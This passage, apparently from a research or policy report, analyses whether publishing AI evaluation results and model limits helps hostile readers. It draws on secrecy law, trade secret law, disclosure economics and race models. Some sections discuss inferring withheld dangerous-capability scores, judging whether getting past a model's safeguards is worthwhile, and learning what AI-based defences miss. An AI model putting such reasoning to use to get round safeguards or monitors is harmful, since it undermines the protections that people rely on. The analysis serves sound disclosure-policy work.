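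BenchPress's errors vary widely around the typical one. It had to give a range of almost 20 points around its estimate to contain the true score 80% of the time. It is least reliable for models whose strengths are unlike those of any other, which are the models a reader would most want to know about. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports weaker results for the same kind of prediction. It tested a newer method on the BenchPress collection with up to 15 of each model's scores visible. The new method had about 23% less error than a standard one, but the standard one was barely better than guessing each benchmark's average. This study used a measure of error that gives extra weight to large misses, which may explain part of the difference.

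### Whether dangerous capabilities are predictable too

Very little of this evidence concerns dangerous capabilities. Of the 133 benchmarks in the main BenchPress study, one tests cybersecurity skills and none tests knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its method needs only a model's release date, which it uses to estimate a general rating and then, from that rating, a score. But the paper checks the method against the past results of 38 models on a general leaderboard, which does not show how accurately it predicts cyber attack capabilities.

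An older paper, *Safetywashing* (2024), found that models that are more capable overall score higher on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A reader could therefore probably make a fair guess at a withheld WMDP score from a model's published scores in science and mathematics. None of these studies reports how many points off such a guess would be.

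The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part of WMDP, warns that a higher score does not by itself show that a model has an operational capability. Scores on practical tasks and results from uplift studies are more direct evidence, but no collection of these results is large enough to support predictions like those of BenchPress.

A model's knowledge is even more weakly correlated with its behavior. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models by their knowledge of biology and chemistry, their resistance to harmful requests and the severity of their harmful answers. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.56 with resistance and 0.47 with severity, where 1 is a perfect match, but with only 12 models either could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety when it could use harmful tools. A hostile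 reader who correctly guesses that a model has dangerous knowledge has therefore learned little about whether the model will share it.

A comparison with another model can reveal more than a correlation can. The *Beam Model Technical Report* combines the results of tests of knowledge, practical tasks, refusals and human uplift into a single judgment that Beam adds an immaterial amount to biological weapons capability compared with an open-weight baseline. A skilled group could run its own tests on the baseline and, if it trusts the comparison, treat the results as an approximate upper limit for Beam.

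Withholding one score hides more when the model is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a reader can predict the score as well as BenchPress predicts ordinary ones, with a 20-point range that contains the true score 80% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and the prediction is 55%, the chance that the true score exceeds the threshold is only about 3%, so withholding it hides very little. If the prediction is 68%, the chance is about 40%, and the reader cannot tell whether the model exceeds the threshold without the exact score. The large misses in the BenchPress study suggest that 3% is too low, but the contrast between the two cases would remain.

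Withholding a score is most useful when the score is near the threshold or would surprise people. But if a developer withholds only such scores, readers can infer that a missing score is probably near the threshold or surprising.

### Harmless facts that add up

Officials who keep government secrets have argued for decades about facts that are harmless alone but sensitive together. In a 1978 court opinion, US judges compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site at Oak Ridge, asked in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) whether the government should classify a collection of facts when each fact in it is public.

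Quist concluded that a collection of open facts should not be classified unless its compiler had added something sensitive by expert judgement. An adversary can gather the same facts himself, so classifying the collection protects nothing and makes people take classification less seriously. Quist relied on what he called the keystone principle, that nobody can divide a secret into pieces that are all safe to release. If someone cuts up a secret photograph, at least one of the pieces has to stay secret. By this principle, when a compilation reveals a secret, officials have already mistakenly released a piece they should have kept.

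Quist says officials deciding whether to release a piece of information should assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything already released on the subject. For a model report, that reader would have seen every earlier report, the public leaderboards and the results of outside evaluators.

Courts did not always agree with Quist. In a case decided in 1982, a reporter had asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. One court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could otherwise request them one unit at a time. A higher court reversed the decision and accepted that the full set was more sensitive than its parts. Meanwhile, the Army had changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units as well,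 which is the remedy under the keystone principle.

The principle is harder to apply when no single piece matters more than the others. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, but nobody can say whether to classify a list of 23, or 499. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar problem with production records, and in a 1959 bulletin it told officials to classify enough of them that nobody could assemble a revealing number.

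Benchmark results can add up in the same way. Suppose five evaluators each test a different step of the croissant task and publish one result. Each result gives readers only 1 bit, but together the five give them 5 bits and show which steps the model fails.

Readers can sometimes infer a withheld result from the results published with it. If a developer reports that its model fails at the whole task of making bread but succeeds at mixing, folding, shaping and baking, and withholds only the result for proving the dough, readers can conclude that the model fails at proving. If the developer had instead reported that the model also fails at folding, that would explain the overall failure, and readers would not know whether the model can do the proving step.

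Quist's solution also assumes that one authority controls all the pieces. But developers, government institutes, companies and academics publish AI evaluations separately, and a developer that withholds a crucial result cannot stop someone else from measuring and publishing it once the model is on sale. A published result can also become sensitive later, when another evaluator supplies the missing piece, and by then it is too late to withdraw it.

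### What a visible redaction reveals

Redaction means removing passages from a published report, whether or not the report marks the cuts. When the cuts are marked, readers can ask how often the developer makes them and why.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have crossed a capability threshold, and developers cut details from the reports on 90% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. That makes 18 cut reports on models that crossed the threshold and 8 on models that did not. A reader who sees a cut should therefore raise the estimated probability that the model crossed from 20% to 69% (18 of 26). Only 2 of the 74 uncut reports are on models that crossed, so a reader who sees no cut should lower the estimate to just under 3%.

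If developers make cuts at the same rate whatever the result, a cut reveals nothing. At a rate of 90% there would be 18 cut reports on models that crossed and 72 on models that did not, and the reader's estimate would stay at 20%. The table shows how the estimate changes as developers cut more of the reports on models below the threshold:

| Cut if the model crossed | Cut if it did not | Estimate after a visible cut | Estimate after an uncut report |
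|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Redacting all reports at the same rate has drawbacks, though. A 90% rate would hide details about 72 models below the threshold instead of 8, and outside researchers would lose the information they need to check those results. A 10% rate would keep most of the harmless reports open but publish the details for 18 of the 20 models that crossed. Rates in between would have both problems to a lesser degree.

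Readers seldom know the true rates and have to estimate them from past reports. Someone who thought it equally likely that developers cut 10% or 90% of the harmless reports would treat the rate as 50% and arrive at 31%. The more often developers cut harmless reports for ordinary commercial reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, the less a cut reveals about danger.

This calculation matters only if the developer is trying to hide whether the model crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum guidance, which lets some disclosures depend on the result, suggests that a developer might still publish the overall level of risk when a model crosses. Readers then already know that it crossed, but the choice of which results to redact may still reveal something. If a report on bread-making gives results for mixing, folding, shaping and baking but redacts the result for proving, readers can tell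 which step to look into. Redacting all five results would give a hostile reader less help, but it would also leave honest readers with less information.

A developer could instead remove passages without marking them. A reader who doesn't notice has no reason to change their estimate of the model's capabilities, but the unmarked omission also deceives regulators and researchers, who will not know what to ask for. A careful adversary may still notice it, for example if last year's report had a table of five tests and this year's has four.

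### Why people read silence as bad news

Economists have a general account of what people infer when someone withholds a fact they could reveal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out versions of it in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants regulators to think its model is harmless.

Suppose models score from 0 to 100 on a test of a dangerous skill, with every score equally likely, and developers can publish their scores or withhold them but cannot lie. If all of them withheld their scores, readers would assume an average of 50, so every developer with a score below 50 would look safer by publishing. Once those developers had published, readers would assume that the remaining scores averaged 75, and developers with scores below 75 would have a reason to publish too. This would continue until only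 a developer with the highest score had nothing to gain by publishing, and readers would take silence to mean that score.

AI developers may have incentives to withhold unfavourable results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects that they may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to weak safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that they have reasons to present their models favourably and may disclose selectively. These are judgements about incentives, and neither paper measures how often developers withhold bad results.

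The argument fails if silence can have an innocent explanation, the most important being that the developer never ran the test. If half of all developers had not run it, and readers could not tell which, the process would stop much earlier. Readers would treat silence as a score of about 59, because it would come both from untested models, which average 50, and from tested models that scored above 59. Any developer with a score above 59 would therefore do better to keep quiet, and readers would estimate even a model that scored 95 at about 59.

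The argument also fails if the drawbacks of publishing outweigh the gain in reputation. A developer might withhold a reassuring result because the details would help an adversary (an information hazard), or because explaining the result would expose a private dataset. If readers know that this happens often, they should not assume the worst when a result is missing. The argument further assumes that readers notice the omission and consider the reason for it, which a busy official reading a long report may not do.

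Readers also disagree about what counts as bad news. A high score on a test of cyber attack may alarm a regulator and impress a customer who wants help with cyber defence. A developer that cares about both may publish high scores as well as low ones, so when it says nothing, readers cannot be sure whether it is hiding a strength or a weakness. A hostile reader may be looking for exactly the dangerous capability that the developer would rather not discuss.

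*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which a developer could block publication of outside evaluators' findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers would then know that the test was run and what it was for, so a missing report would look worse than if nobody had announced the assessment. The paper raises the opposite concern, that the public may take participation as a sign that the developer's practices were adequate. The same disclosure could reassure casual readers while leading experts to suspect a problem.

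### Neither confirming nor denying

The standard way for governments to stop people from drawing conclusions from silence is to reply that they can neither confirm nor deny something. In the United States this is often called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist later asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would not say whether any existed.

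The reply "I can neither confirm nor deny it" works only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. If an official says "no" whenever the answer is no and gives this reply whenever the answer is yes, the reply reveals that the answer is yes. This is an extreme case of the problem with redactions, since the official withholds the answer 100% of the time when it is yes and never when it is no.

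A developer using the reply would have to give it for every model it tests for a certain capability, including models that clearly lack the capability. It could no longer reassure the public by saying what a model cannot do, and regulators would lose evidence they might want. The rule would also have to cover whether the developer tested for the capability at all, since naming an unusual test can create an attention hazard. A broad rule about all biological tests would reveal less than a refusal to discuss one narrow skill.

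Past reports make such a rule hard to adopt. Suppose a developer said for three years that its models could not guide a beginner through a particular task, and this year it declines to comment. Regular readers will suspect that the new model can. Some companies have already said they cannot rule out their models helping novices in biology, and readers would still know this if those companies stopped commenting. A developer can still avoid the problem for a capability it has never discussed by deciding what to publish before it sees the results. It would also have to announce that decision, or readers could not tell it from one made afterwards.

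## How knowing a model's limits can help someone who means harm

Governments and companies kept their failures secret long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous skills. Their reasons give some idea of what a hostile reader might gain from learning what a model cannot do.

### Failure as a secret in older fields

Quist wrote a manual for the US officials who decide what to classify. One chapter, *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, lists ten ways in which scientific or technical information can help an adversary. It can reveal:

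1. areas of technology that could bring a significant advantage
2. what is achievable
3. the principle behind an achievement
4. areas where one's own knowledge is weak
5. areas where it is strong
6. problems that are not readily apparent
7. which methods of solving a problem work, which do not, and which is best
8. the key operating parameters of a process
9. detailed know-how about processes or equipment
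10. data that confirm what the adversary has already found.

Knowing which methods fail "saves an adversary from wasting time and money on methods that will not work". An adversary that can confirm its own results becomes more confident in them and makes faster progress. Information about a country's weak areas is sensitive because it shows an enemy where the country is unprepared. Quist cites Ross Gunn, a Navy scientist who told a Senate committee in 1945 that secrecy was meant to keep the enemy from finding out both what you know and "what you don't know".

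According to Quist, officials have to estimate how much a piece of information would help an adversary, as well as show that it would help. The amount depends on what the adversary already knows. He gives the example of a warhead that cost the United States about $10 million to develop. By one estimate, an adversary who knew which technical approach had worked could have developed it for about $2 million. A list of failed approaches would usually save less, because the adversary would still have to find the one that worked.

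American trade secret law can also protect knowledge of what doesn't work. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a template for state laws, covers information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Under the official commentary, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces, this includes "lengthy and expensive research which proves that a certain process will not work". WIPO's guide to trade secrets gives more everyday examples, such as unsuccessful attempts to interest customers in a product.

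A failure earns no income, so its value is hard to measure. Giri, Pastor and Freed (2023), in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*, argue that the only workable measure is what the other side would have spent to discover the failure for itself, regardless of what the original owner spent. They discuss the self-driving car company Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former employee had taken information about "dead-end designs". Suppose Waymo had failed ten times before it succeeded. Knowing about all ten failures would have saved Uber the full cost only if Uber would otherwise have made the same ten mistakes. When nobody knows which mistakes the other side would have made, an expert can give each one a probability and calculate the expected saving.

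Some lawyers think the law should not protect knowledge of failures at all. *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (Ferzacca, 2020) collects their criticisms, including that nobody can say what it means to "use" a failure. In the extreme case, an engineer who changed jobs would have to repeat all her old mistakes, at the same cost, to prove that she was not using what she knew. Hostile use of a published AI limit would likewise be hard to detect, because the only sign of it may be an attempt that someone never made.

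### Five uses of a published limit

The table lists five ways a hostile reader could use a published limit of an AI model, as suggested by these older fields. "Documented" means that officials, lawyers or researchers have described the use in another field. All five uses are still conjecture for AI models.

| Use | In the croissant task | Status outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a dead end | He stops relying on the model for a recipe it cannot give | Documented in classification and trade secret law |
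| Choosing another tool | He switches to a model that passed the same test | Conjectured from the value of knowing which method is best |
| Hiring a person for the weak step | He uses the model for the dough and pays a baker to do the shaping | Conjectured |
| Confirming a failed attempt | He learns that his flat croissants were probably the model's fault | Documented in classification |
| Learning what AI-based defences miss | He learns that a shop's AI inspector cannot tell stale croissants from fresh ones | Documented for other kinds of defence |

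A report is most useful to someone who means harm and is looking for another tool when it compares several models, because a model that succeeds where the others fail stands out. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards, but it gives no example of anyone using a report this way.

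Someone who wants to hire a person to make up for a model's weakness needs a result for each step of the task, because an overall failure doesn't show which skills are missing. In Anthropic's robot dog project, a team with Claude made good progress on a job that the model could not do alone, which shows that people can make up for a model's weakness. But those people were working with the model, and nobody had given them a list of its limits. A criminal who hires a specialist also takes the risk that the specialist might go to the police.

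Published confirmation that a model failed matters most to people who cannot tell whether they or the model caused their own failure. Suppose a novice thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can guide him through the croissant task. He uses the model clumsily, so even if it has this ability, his attempts have only a 20% chance of revealing it. If he fails, his estimate should drop only to about 35%. If he then reads that experts also failed, using a test that detects the ability 70% of the time when it exists, his estimate should drop to about 14%. But if he and the experts left out the same necessary tool, the published result would wrongly confirm that the model cannot help, and he might give up on a model that could have helped him.

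The last use in the table is different because the limit belongs to a model that someone else relies on for protection. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* notes that an attacker can sometimes use knowledge of how a detection system works to avoid it. Whether publishing a weakness does more good than harm depends partly on how easily defenders can fix it. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. A model that cannot recognise something may be more like the locks than the software, because the developer may have to retrain it. Defenders can add another check in the meantime, but only if they know about the weakness.

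### What a published failure saves

Suppose someone can reach his goal by two routes. Route A relies on the model, takes 10 weeks and will work if the model has the necessary ability. Route B doesn't use the model, takes 30 weeks and always works. At first he thinks there is a 40% chance that the model has the ability. The developer then reports that the model failed the test with the 70% detection rate, which lowers that estimate to one in six.

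If he had missed the report and tried route A first, he would have spent 10 weeks on it, with a five-in-six chance of needing another 30 for route B. The average is 10 + (5/6 × 30) = 35 weeks. Because he saw the report of the failure, he goes straight to route B and finishes in 30 weeks, saving five weeks on average.

Trying route A first would have been a sensible choice without the report. At a 40% chance of success, he would have expected to need 10 + (0.6 × 30) = 28 weeks. Route A is worth trying first as long as its chance of success is above one third, because it costs 10 weeks and may save 30. A published failure therefore saves time only for readers whose estimates it moves from above one third to below it:

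| Estimate before | Estimate after the failure | Plan before | Plan after | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | Route B | Route B | 0 |
| 40% | 17% | Route A first | Route B | 5 |
| 80% | 55% | Route A first | Route A first | 0 |

The model's failure on this test changes the plans of readers who start between 33% and about 63%. A test that found the ability 95% of the time would change the plans of readers who start between 33% and about 91%, and it would save the reader who started at 40% nine weeks instead of five. At least in this example, better evaluations help a larger number of hostile readers and save each of them more time.

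Unlike published failures, which are more useful to people who trusted the model, published successes are more useful to people who doubted it. The reader who gave the model a 40% chance of working was going to try route A anyway, so learning that it works would not change his plan. The reader who gave it a 10% chance was going to take route B, and a published success would cut his project from 30 weeks to 10.

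Five weeks can matter a great deal to someone who is short of time. If his money will last only 30 weeks, trying route A first leaves him 20 weeks for route B, which is not enough, so his overall chance of success is one in six. If he knows of the published failure, he goes straight to route B and is certain to succeed. Quist also argues that time sometimes matters more than effort. He repeats a claim that secrecy and other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons delayed uranium enrichment in Brazil and South Africa. The delays supposedly gave leaders who opposed nuclear weapons time to gain power and end the programmes. But secrecy was only one cause of the delays, and years of delay to a national programme are very different from five weeks.

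### When the result puts someone off

If route B is out of reach, perhaps because it takes training that the reader does not have, he can only try route A or give up. Before reading the report, he thought 10 weeks of work would give him a 40% chance of success. Now he thinks the chance is about 17%. He will give up if he needs a chance better than 25%, but if he would accept 10%, he will go ahead and the report will have made no difference.

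When the report deters people, it prevents some harm, because one in six of them would have succeeded. The same report can stop a novice and speed up a trained group. In the example, deterring five novices prevents as much expected harm as the report causes by helping one skilled person who would otherwise have run out of time. If the skilled person has plenty of time, the report only brings the harm forward by five weeks, and deterring even one novice may outweigh that. The actual balance would depend on how many readers of each kind there are and how much damage each could do.

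Deterrence also depends on how much people trust the result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises policymakers and researchers to treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and to keep a margin of safety. A hostile reader who followed this advice would be less likely to give up and more likely to try the model anyway, so the result would save him less time.

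Someone who gives up on one model after reading an evaluation report about its limits may switch to another. The evaluation report then prevents harm only if the other model fails too or if the person loses interest while looking for it.

### Testing the model oneself

One objection is that a hostile reader with access to the model can test it himself and so does not need the report. In the example, suppose he can run an equally good test in one week. He should run it before committing ten weeks to route A. If the model fails, he will finish route B after 31 weeks instead of 30. The report therefore saves him at most a week, and nothing if he has already run the test.

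People made a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* takes into account what attackers could discover for themselves, but rejects the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned that way, none would hold anything back, so the paper advises researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

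Trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Commentary reproduced by WIPO cites a 1974 case about a camera on open sale. Buyers could take it apart and work out its alleged secrets in several days, and the court refused to protect them. But what a product reveals can remain a trade secret if taking it apart is slow and expensive. By that standard, a limit that any user could find in an afternoon is hardly a secret, but one that took months of skilled work to find may be.

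For AI models, the objection is weakest when the reader cannot test the model. Before release, only the developer and the people it chooses can test a model, and they may not know everything about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that sharing internal test results, even with outside evaluators, increases security risks. A company that puts security first may therefore give evaluators only a high-level summary of its tests.

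Someone who cannot test a model usually cannot use it either, so learning its limits may not change their plans. Knowing the limits would help someone who was deciding whether to wait for the model's release or try to steal it, or whose target already used the model for defence.

Safeguards cause a similar problem for models already on sale, because an adversary may depend on the model report to learn how a model performs without them. If the report shows that the model fails even then, he learns that getting past the safeguards would not be worth the trouble. This might save him weeks of work or persuade him to leave the safeguards alone. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that tests without safeguards are necessary to prepare for the worst case, even if adversaries are extremely unlikely to defeat the safeguards.

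Even with full access, a reader may not be able to run an equally good test. When the model has the ability, the clumsy novice's own test detects it only one time in five. If the model failed his test, his estimate would still be 35%, above one third, so he would try route A, just as he would if it passed. He therefore has no reason to spend a week on the test. If he can use route B, the published failure saves him the full five weeks.

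Published results can also spare an adversary trials that require many experts or special facilities. In 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had released very few details about how fuel elements distort and corrode inside reactors. Other countries could learn these details only through slow work in unusual facilities, and the commission was willing to slow its own progress somewhat to make them do that work.

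A published limit most helps someone who has another way to reach their goal but can't easily find the limit themselves. A trained laboratory scientist with little experience of language models might be such a person. Skilled groups that are good with models gain less because they can run their own tests, as do novices, who often have no other method to turn to.

### The Manhattan Project's rule

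The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a rule for facts that an adversary could discover for itself. In August 1945, the War Department published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, officials thought that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. Under one of their tests, a fact did not need to be secret if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

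Quist treated this as a limit of 15 scientist-years and still thought the limit appropriate more than 45 years later. He knew of no other case where officials had put a number on the effort. The rule assumes that scientists already understand the principles and need only do fairly straightforward work, such as measuring how readily an element absorbs neutrons.

Without any such limit, officials can object to almost anything. Quist retells a story in which a security officer reprimanded a scientist for mentioning a secret number in public. The scientist pointed out that the number was in the Smyth Report. The officer replied that the report gave it in pounds per square inch, and that by giving it in kilograms per square centimetre the scientist had made it easier for the Russians.

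The 15-scientist test was only one of several conditions. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, prints them in three groups:

- The fact was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew the fact, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and the project's overall success.
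- The fact had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year.

Quist says that a fact had to meet at least one condition in each group. But the text he prints joins the last two groups with "or", so it is unclear whether being easy to discover was enough for a useful fact to qualify. The Smyth Report also left out how to construct a bomb, regardless of the other conditions.

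Many negative results about released AI models would easily pass the 15-scientist test. One person can run a public benchmark on a released model in much less than a year, and a two-day session with a pastry chef is also well within the limit. The large biology trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to the limit. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent 23,868 hours in the laboratory, or about 12 years of full-time work. That is under 15 years, and adjusting for the participants' inexperience would lower it further, but it excludes the time of the staff who ran the trial. The trial could not rule out a doubling in success rates, and one large enough to do so might easily exceed the limit.

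The rule works less well for unreleased models. A foreign team can measure a physical constant without American help because it is the same in every laboratory, but a team in a college laboratory cannot directly measure a model's performance if it cannot run the model. Scientists might still be able to deduce some of the model's ordinary benchmark scores from a few published ones, which would satisfy one of the other conditions. There is much less evidence that they could do this for dangerous capabilities.

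The rule also assumes an adversary that can assemble 15 scientists, such as a state, rather than a lone novice. Quist warns against considering only the most advanced adversary, even among states. The Soviet Union had already mastered certain ways of enriching uranium, but the United States still kept its own methods secret because they would have helped countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A developer worried about small groups would need a much lower limit, perhaps what two or three people could find in a month.

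Even with a lower limit, the rule measures only how hard a fact is to discover, not how much it would help. Giri and colleagues try to estimate that help by asking which mistakes a competitor would have made. An evaluation that took 20 scientist-years would fail the Manhattan Project's test, so its result might stay secret. But if the result lowered the reader's estimate in the two-route example from 40% to one in six, it would save him only five weeks.

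## What rival developers and states learn, and how soon a published limit expires

A rival developer or government can use an evaluation report in a dangerous way without wanting to hurt anyone. It can use the report to judge how far ahead or behind it is, and then decide how much time to spend on safety.

Shevlane and colleagues describe two risks of sharing evaluation results. Results shared before a model's release could alert competitors to a coming product, and they might rush out their own. Scores on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a competitor could learn from them that it is behind and give up some safety work to catch up. To address these risks, the paper sketches a policy under which developers would promptly tell each other about serious cases of a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Until release, they would share only one kind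 of information about capabilities, which is whether a model had crossed certain high thresholds.

Both worries are about models that do well. A negative result could calm a competitor that had feared a more capable model, or show another that the leader is close enough to catch.

### A model of a race

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) work out when each effect should be larger. In their model, two states race to build a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. If the state wins, its technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

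A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η (eta) measures how much the state minds losing. The probability that the first state wins is exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance levels and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

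The effect of information is easiest to see in a fully decisive race, where the better performer always wins. Suppose η is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), or about 0.53, whoever it is racing against. If both capabilities are public, it chooses the gap between them divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then:

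| Rival's capability | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

Public information makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safe. The average risk depends on how often races are close and how dangerous the close ones are. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average risk of about 38% with public information and 30% with secrecy. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, secrecy is slightly worse, at 65% compared with 63% for public information.

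Openness is safer in less decisive races, where luck plays a larger part. A leader in such a race gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, so it stops doing so. In the paper's main simulation, public information is the riskier condition only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6. As *m* approaches 0, both states choose full safety whatever they know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and high near the end or in a well-established field. If so, publishing a limit is safest while it is still unclear how to overcome it. Enmity (η) also matters. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.9, a leader only 0.1 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.11. A company that can still sell its product from second place is probably closer to an enmity of 0.2 than a government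 that thinks losing would threaten its security.

The model also finds that risk is at least as high when each state knows its own capability as when no state knows even its own. Taken literally, this would count against all testing, even if nobody published the results. But the model leaves out the main benefit of a test, which is that a developer may discover a danger and fix it, so readers should be careful about applying it to evaluations.

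Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A credible Soviet admission of weakness might have prevented that race. Similarly, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that a close rival was slightly ahead, and they sped up their own satellite programme.

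These cases show that both effects can happen, but not how often each one prevails, because they were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument. The missile case also depends on credibility, which an AI developer may lack because competitors know it has reasons to look harmless to regulators.

### Whether people who fall behind take more risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After the first five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being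 the last.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

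The evidence that people copy a rival who cuts corners is stronger than the evidence that they take risks because they are behind. A capability report mostly reveals who is ahead, which had the weaker effect. The experiment varied only the level of risk, and players could always see their rivals' moves, so it cannot show how they would have acted if they had known less about each other.

### When a failure becomes a target

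Other developers can also learn what to work on from a published failure. Suppose an evaluator reports that every leading model fails at shaping croissants. A company that sells a cooking assistant then knows what to fix and what to advertise afterward.

The best-documented case is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation created partly to attract such work. It is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions and no stated goal. The score divides the number of moves a typical successful human needs by the number the model needs and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many moves on a level gets 1%. People can solve every game, but the best model when the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

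The foundation runs prize competitions on its benchmarks, and the 2024 competition drew 1,430 teams. It also publishes analyses of how models fail. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes common failures of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For example, they sometimes saw what a move had changed without working out the general rule, or mistook the puzzle for a different game. Anyone can follow the models' reasoning move by move in replays of the public games.

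At least one developer followed up on this kind of work. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Bigio and Sanders of OpenAI thank the foundation for an analysis that prompted them to look closer. They blame a generic harness, the software that connects a model to a test, for discarding the model's earlier reasoning. They recommend keeping that reasoning and condensing long conversations instead of cutting them off. Publication led to a higher score through different settings rather than a better model. The published limit was partly a false negative, and a user with the right settings would not have run into it.

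Developers can also train on a published failure. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model write new puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and learn from the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmarks' own numbering of colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmarks. This shows that the model was familiar with such puzzles, but it doesn't show why.

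The training loop needs an easy and reliable way to check answers, which software offers but laboratory work often does not. A published failure in software, and so probably in cyber attack, is therefore easier to use as a training target than one in laboratory work. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model for an attack, but they may have good reasons to train the ordinary skills an attack would use.

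A higher score on the target does not always mean that the limit has gone. When researchers at Duke designed a harness around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps 110 of its 135 games private and makes them different in kind from the public ones. This lets it report that models fail without releasing material that developers could train on. Evaluators could do the same with a test of a dangerous skill.

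### How fast two published limits fell

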